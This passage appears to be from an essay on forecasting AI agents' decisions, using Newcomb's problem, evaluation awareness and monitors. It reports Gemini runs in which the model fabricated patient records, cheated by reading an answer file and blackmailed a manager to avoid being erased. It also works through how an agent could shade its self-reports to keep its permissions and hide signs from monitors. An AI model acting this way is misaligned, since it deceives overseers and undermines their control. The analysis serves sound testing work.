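Under evidential decision theory, taking one box is rational only if the choice is still evidence about the prediction. Neal discusses a story by Viger, Hefer and Viger in which a predictor asks a contestant only whether she is a philosophy graduate student. She is, and she knows that nearly all such students take both boxes. She can conclude that the opaque box is empty before she decides, so her choice gives her no further evidence, and she should take both boxes under both evidential and causal decision theory.

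The database agent would be in her position if it knew that it had deleted nine databases out of ten and that the monitor based its forecast only on this general record. The agent could then work out the forecast without being shown it. If the monitor used a probe, the forecast would be harder to work out because the agent can't look up the probe's reading, so the agent's choice would remain evidence of the forecast.

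Chance also weakens the connection. Neal considers people who use a random draw to take one box with probability 0.8. A predictor who can identify them will predict one box for all of them. Once a person has settled on 0.8, the draw shows only whether the predictor was right. Similarly, if sampling decides whether an agent deletes a database, the result is weak evidence of what the monitor forecast before the draw.

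A predictor could also simulate the person who is choosing. Neal thinks that only simulation could make predictions of people almost perfect, and that simulating a person's thoughts may never be possible. If it were possible, people facing the boxes couldn't tell whether they were the original or the simulation. The simulation's choice causes the prediction, so Neal concludes that even a causal reasoner should take one box.

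Simulating a language model means running it again. Suppose the engineers forecast the database agent's choice by running one copy of it on the same transcript, and the agent thinks it is equally likely to be the copy or the original. Asking will get the original a fast server, worth 10 points, if the agent is the copy, while deleting will save 1 point if it is the original. A causal agent that cares how the original's session turns out would now ask as well, because asking is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5 points and deleting 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. Neal finds that when there are several unreliable simulations, a person may do best by choosing at random, which would lower the highest accuracy any forecaster could reach.

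### What language models say about the boxes

In 2024, the decision theorist Caspar Oesterheld and others released a set of multiple-choice questions about problems like Newcomb's. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, says the set has 407 questions with a correct answer and 130 about attitudes, such as whether to take one box. Random guessing would get 40% of the 407 right. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) quotes one of these, which asks whether someone about to face a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes should buy and wear a sleep mask. One of the attitude questions asks whether to cooperate with an exact copy of oneself when neither can see what the other does.

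According to *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder*, the 2024 study found that models were more likely to take one box if they did better on the questions with correct answers, and also if they were more capable in general. The same post reports an informal check in early 2026 in which seven models, including Claude Opus 4.5, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3, all chose one box when asked for their personal answers.

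The author then reduced the large prize to $1,001. With the prizes this close, the predictor must be more than 99.95% accurate for evidential reasoning to favour taking one box. DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 switched to taking both boxes. DeepSeek had assumed 99% accuracy, which makes one box worth about $990 and both worth about $1,010. Grok 4 calculated the same amounts but still took one box.

The answers also don't fit simple evidential reasoning on the smoking question, because every model that answered chose to smoke, although Kimi was not confident. The author suggests that the answers come closest to functional decision theory, in which an agent asks what result its decision procedure should produce wherever somebody runs or models it. The theory recommends taking one box because a good predictor models the agent's procedure, but it gives no reason to avoid smoking because a gene for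 smoking and cancer doesn't model that procedure.

The check used only a few prompts per model, and the models were probably trained on many discussions of these puzzles. Their answers show which solution they endorse, but they may act differently if their instructions mention a monitor. Engineers could test this by running the agent with the rewards in the table and varying the monitor's stated accuracy. An evidential agent would change its decision at about 55%, and a causal agent would delete at every accuracy.

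There is better evidence about humans. Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, studied 1,305 people, most of whom could take either a box that might hold $3 or the box plus a guaranteed dollar. Telling participants that an AI had predicted their choice, rather than that a random device had filled the box, multiplied their odds of giving up the dollar by 3.39. Evidential reasoning would favor giving up the dollar only if the AI was right more than 67% of the time, but participants put its accuracy at about 62% on average, so this reasoning probably doesn't explain all of the effect. The study doesn't show how a language model would respond.

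### Suspecting a test

Outside thought experiments, models seldom read that a monitor has predicted their choice. They much more often suspect that they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Developers use tests to forecast how a model will behave in deployment, so a model that recognizes a test could infer that its behaviour will be used in a forecast. Unlike the predictor in Newcomb's problem, the testers see the decision and can respond to it afterwards, so even a purely causal agent may have a reason to act differently when it suspects a test.

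Anthropic's Claude Opus misbehaved less when its reasoning mentioned a test, and more when researchers used steering to suppress such mentions. This is evidence for researchers' common assumption that models behave better when they notice a test, but Google DeepMind's interpretability team found a different pattern in Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The team collected 560 runs from three sets of tasks. In one task, an agent has to complete a clinic's patient records before an audit but finds that some of the data doesn't exist, so it must make up the missing entries or fail. In another, it has to guess a number from unreliable hints, but it can find the answer in a file. The instructions ask it not to cheat, and in half the runs they add that it may give up. In the third, it learns that a manager is about to erase it and that it could blackmail him.

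A judge model read Gemini's full reasoning and marked the runs in which Gemini clearly treated the situation as artificial. Unethical actions were almost as common in those runs as overall. Their frequency rose or fell depending on what Gemini thought the situation was.

| What Gemini took the situation to be | Unethical actions, compared with all runs |
|---|---|
| A trap, such as bait or an attempt to trick it | Gemini avoided them |
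| A test of its ethics or safety | Less frequent |
| A puzzle or a test of ability | More frequent |
| A simulation or role-play with no real consequences | More frequent |

In one run, Gemini described the blackmail in its reasoning as the solution to a puzzle. In another, it identified the task as an ethics test but still manipulated the data, and called the task "an incredibly clever puzzle". An agent that responds this way does what it thinks the scenario's author expects, which resembles guessing a forecast and then conforming to it.

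These results don't show that the interpretation caused the behaviour. The trap and simulation groups contained few runs, and the judge was another Gemini model, although GPT-5.4 gave similar results when it checked some of the runs. The team thinks it unlikely that Gemini wrote about puzzles to excuse what it was going to do anyway, because such tests usually score a model's actions, so an excuse wouldn't help it. *Testing Scheming Drivers on Instrumental Convergence Evals* also reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate of misaligned responses varied with its awareness of tests and of attempts to trick it.

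A test can therefore give a rate that is too high or too low. Suppose the database agent deletes without asking in 10% of runs when it suspects a trap, 60% when it sees a puzzle, and 30% when it takes the situation to be real. If it suspects a trap in four-fifths of the tests and sees a puzzle in the rest, the measured rate will be 20%. With the proportions reversed, it will be 50%. Unless the engineers know which interpretation was more common, they can't treat either figure as an upper or lower limit. The agent could also mistake a real server for a puzzle, so the puzzle results may be relevant to its work.

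A probe trained on test sessions would have the same problem, since it would learn to predict what the agent does when it suspects a trap or sees a puzzle. Probes for evaluation awareness could help sort the sessions, but they have often failed on new kinds of prompt. Steering could also help. If a model behaves well in tests but misbehaves once steering has reduced its suspicion, developers have found something worth investigating. Google DeepMind's team considers the reverse result much less informative. If a model misbehaves in tests and improves under steering, the improvement may only be a side effect of the steering, so it is weak evidence that the model can be trusted.

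### Why a model may shade its self-reports

If engineers ask an agent whether it would delete an unused database without permission, the question looks very much like a test. The agent may also expect its answer to affect whether they restrict its access, retrain it or choose another model. If it has learned to prefer some of these outcomes over others, the most accurate answer may not lead to the outcome it prefers.

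Suppose the agent deletes without asking in 30% of cases and knows this. The engineers have told it that they grade its self-predictions by the Brier score, and that they will block its delete command if it predicts a rate above 20%. Predicting 20% instead of 30% worsens its expected score by only (0.3 − 0.2)² = 0.01. If keeping the command is worth more than that to the agent, it does better by predicting 20%.

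More generally, an agent with a true rate p gains by shading its report to 0.2 if

(p − 0.2)² < v,

where v is the value of keeping the command, measured on the same scale as the score. If v is 0.04, every agent with a true rate between 20% and 40% will report 20%. The engineers can no longer tell these agents apart, or distinguish them from an agent whose true rate is 20%. If they test many agents, a cluster of reports just below the limit would be a warning sign. With only one agent, they would have to compare its report with its behaviour.

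This calculation requires an agent that weighs the consequences of its answer, but training could produce the same bias without such reasoning, and Contreras suspects that it does. An agent might also shade its answer in the other direction, describing itself as bolder than it is, if it expects cautious agents to be given slower and more restricted work.

Engineers can reduce the incentive by not basing decisions about the agent on its own answers, but the agent also has to believe this. They could instead rely on a monitor that reads the agent's activations or reasoning. However, training a model against a monitor can make the monitor less informative, because the model may learn to hide the signs the monitor detects instead of changing its behaviour.

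### Six assumptions and how to test them

Every forecast of an agent's decision relies on an assumption about how the agent responds to being forecast. In the table, the probe's output is hidden from the agent, and self-reports come from a separate conversation unless otherwise noted.

| Assumption about the agent | Forecasts from probes | Forecasts from self-reports | How to test the assumption |
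|---|---|---|---|
| It is unaware of any forecast | As accurate as on similar past sessions | Limited only by how well it knows itself | Search its reasoning for mentions of tests or monitors, then remove details that look artificial and see whether its decisions change |
| It is aware but indifferent | Unchanged | Unchanged | Add a line saying that a monitor has made a prediction; its reasoning may mention this, but its decisions stay the same |
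| It conforms to what it thinks the forecast was | Reliable only if the training sessions gave it similar hints about what people expected | May come true because it has read its own answer, if the question and the task share a conversation | Vary the hints; its decisions move towards the expected action |
| It defies what it thinks the forecast was | Reliable only if the training sessions gave it similar hints; a forecast it can guess may fail | May prove false for the same reason, if the question and the task share a conversation | Vary the hints; its decisions move away from the expected action |
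| It treats its choice as evidence of the forecast | Likely to fail if the rewards or the monitor's believed accuracy differ from those in training | Likely to be wrong if the question leaves out the monitor or the rewards | Attach a reward to the prediction and vary the monitor's stated accuracy; its decisions change near the calculated threshold |
| It reports strategically | Largely unaffected if the training labels are actual decisions, but biased if they are self-reports | Biased towards whatever answer it expects to bring better treatment | Vary what it believes will follow from its answer; its reports change although its decisions don't |

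An agent can fit several rows at once. It might be indifferent to the monitor when it decides but still report strategically when asked about its habits. Which row it fits can also depend on the cue, as Gemini's responses to traps and puzzles suggest.

The engineers could run most of these tests on copies of the agent, using one transcript and changing a line or two in each version. If the agent normally deletes in 30% of runs, they would need about 350 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 40%, or about 90 to detect a rise to 50%. As in the proposed experiment with revealed forecasts, they would also need a control, such as a version with a line about a monitor that records the server's temperature.
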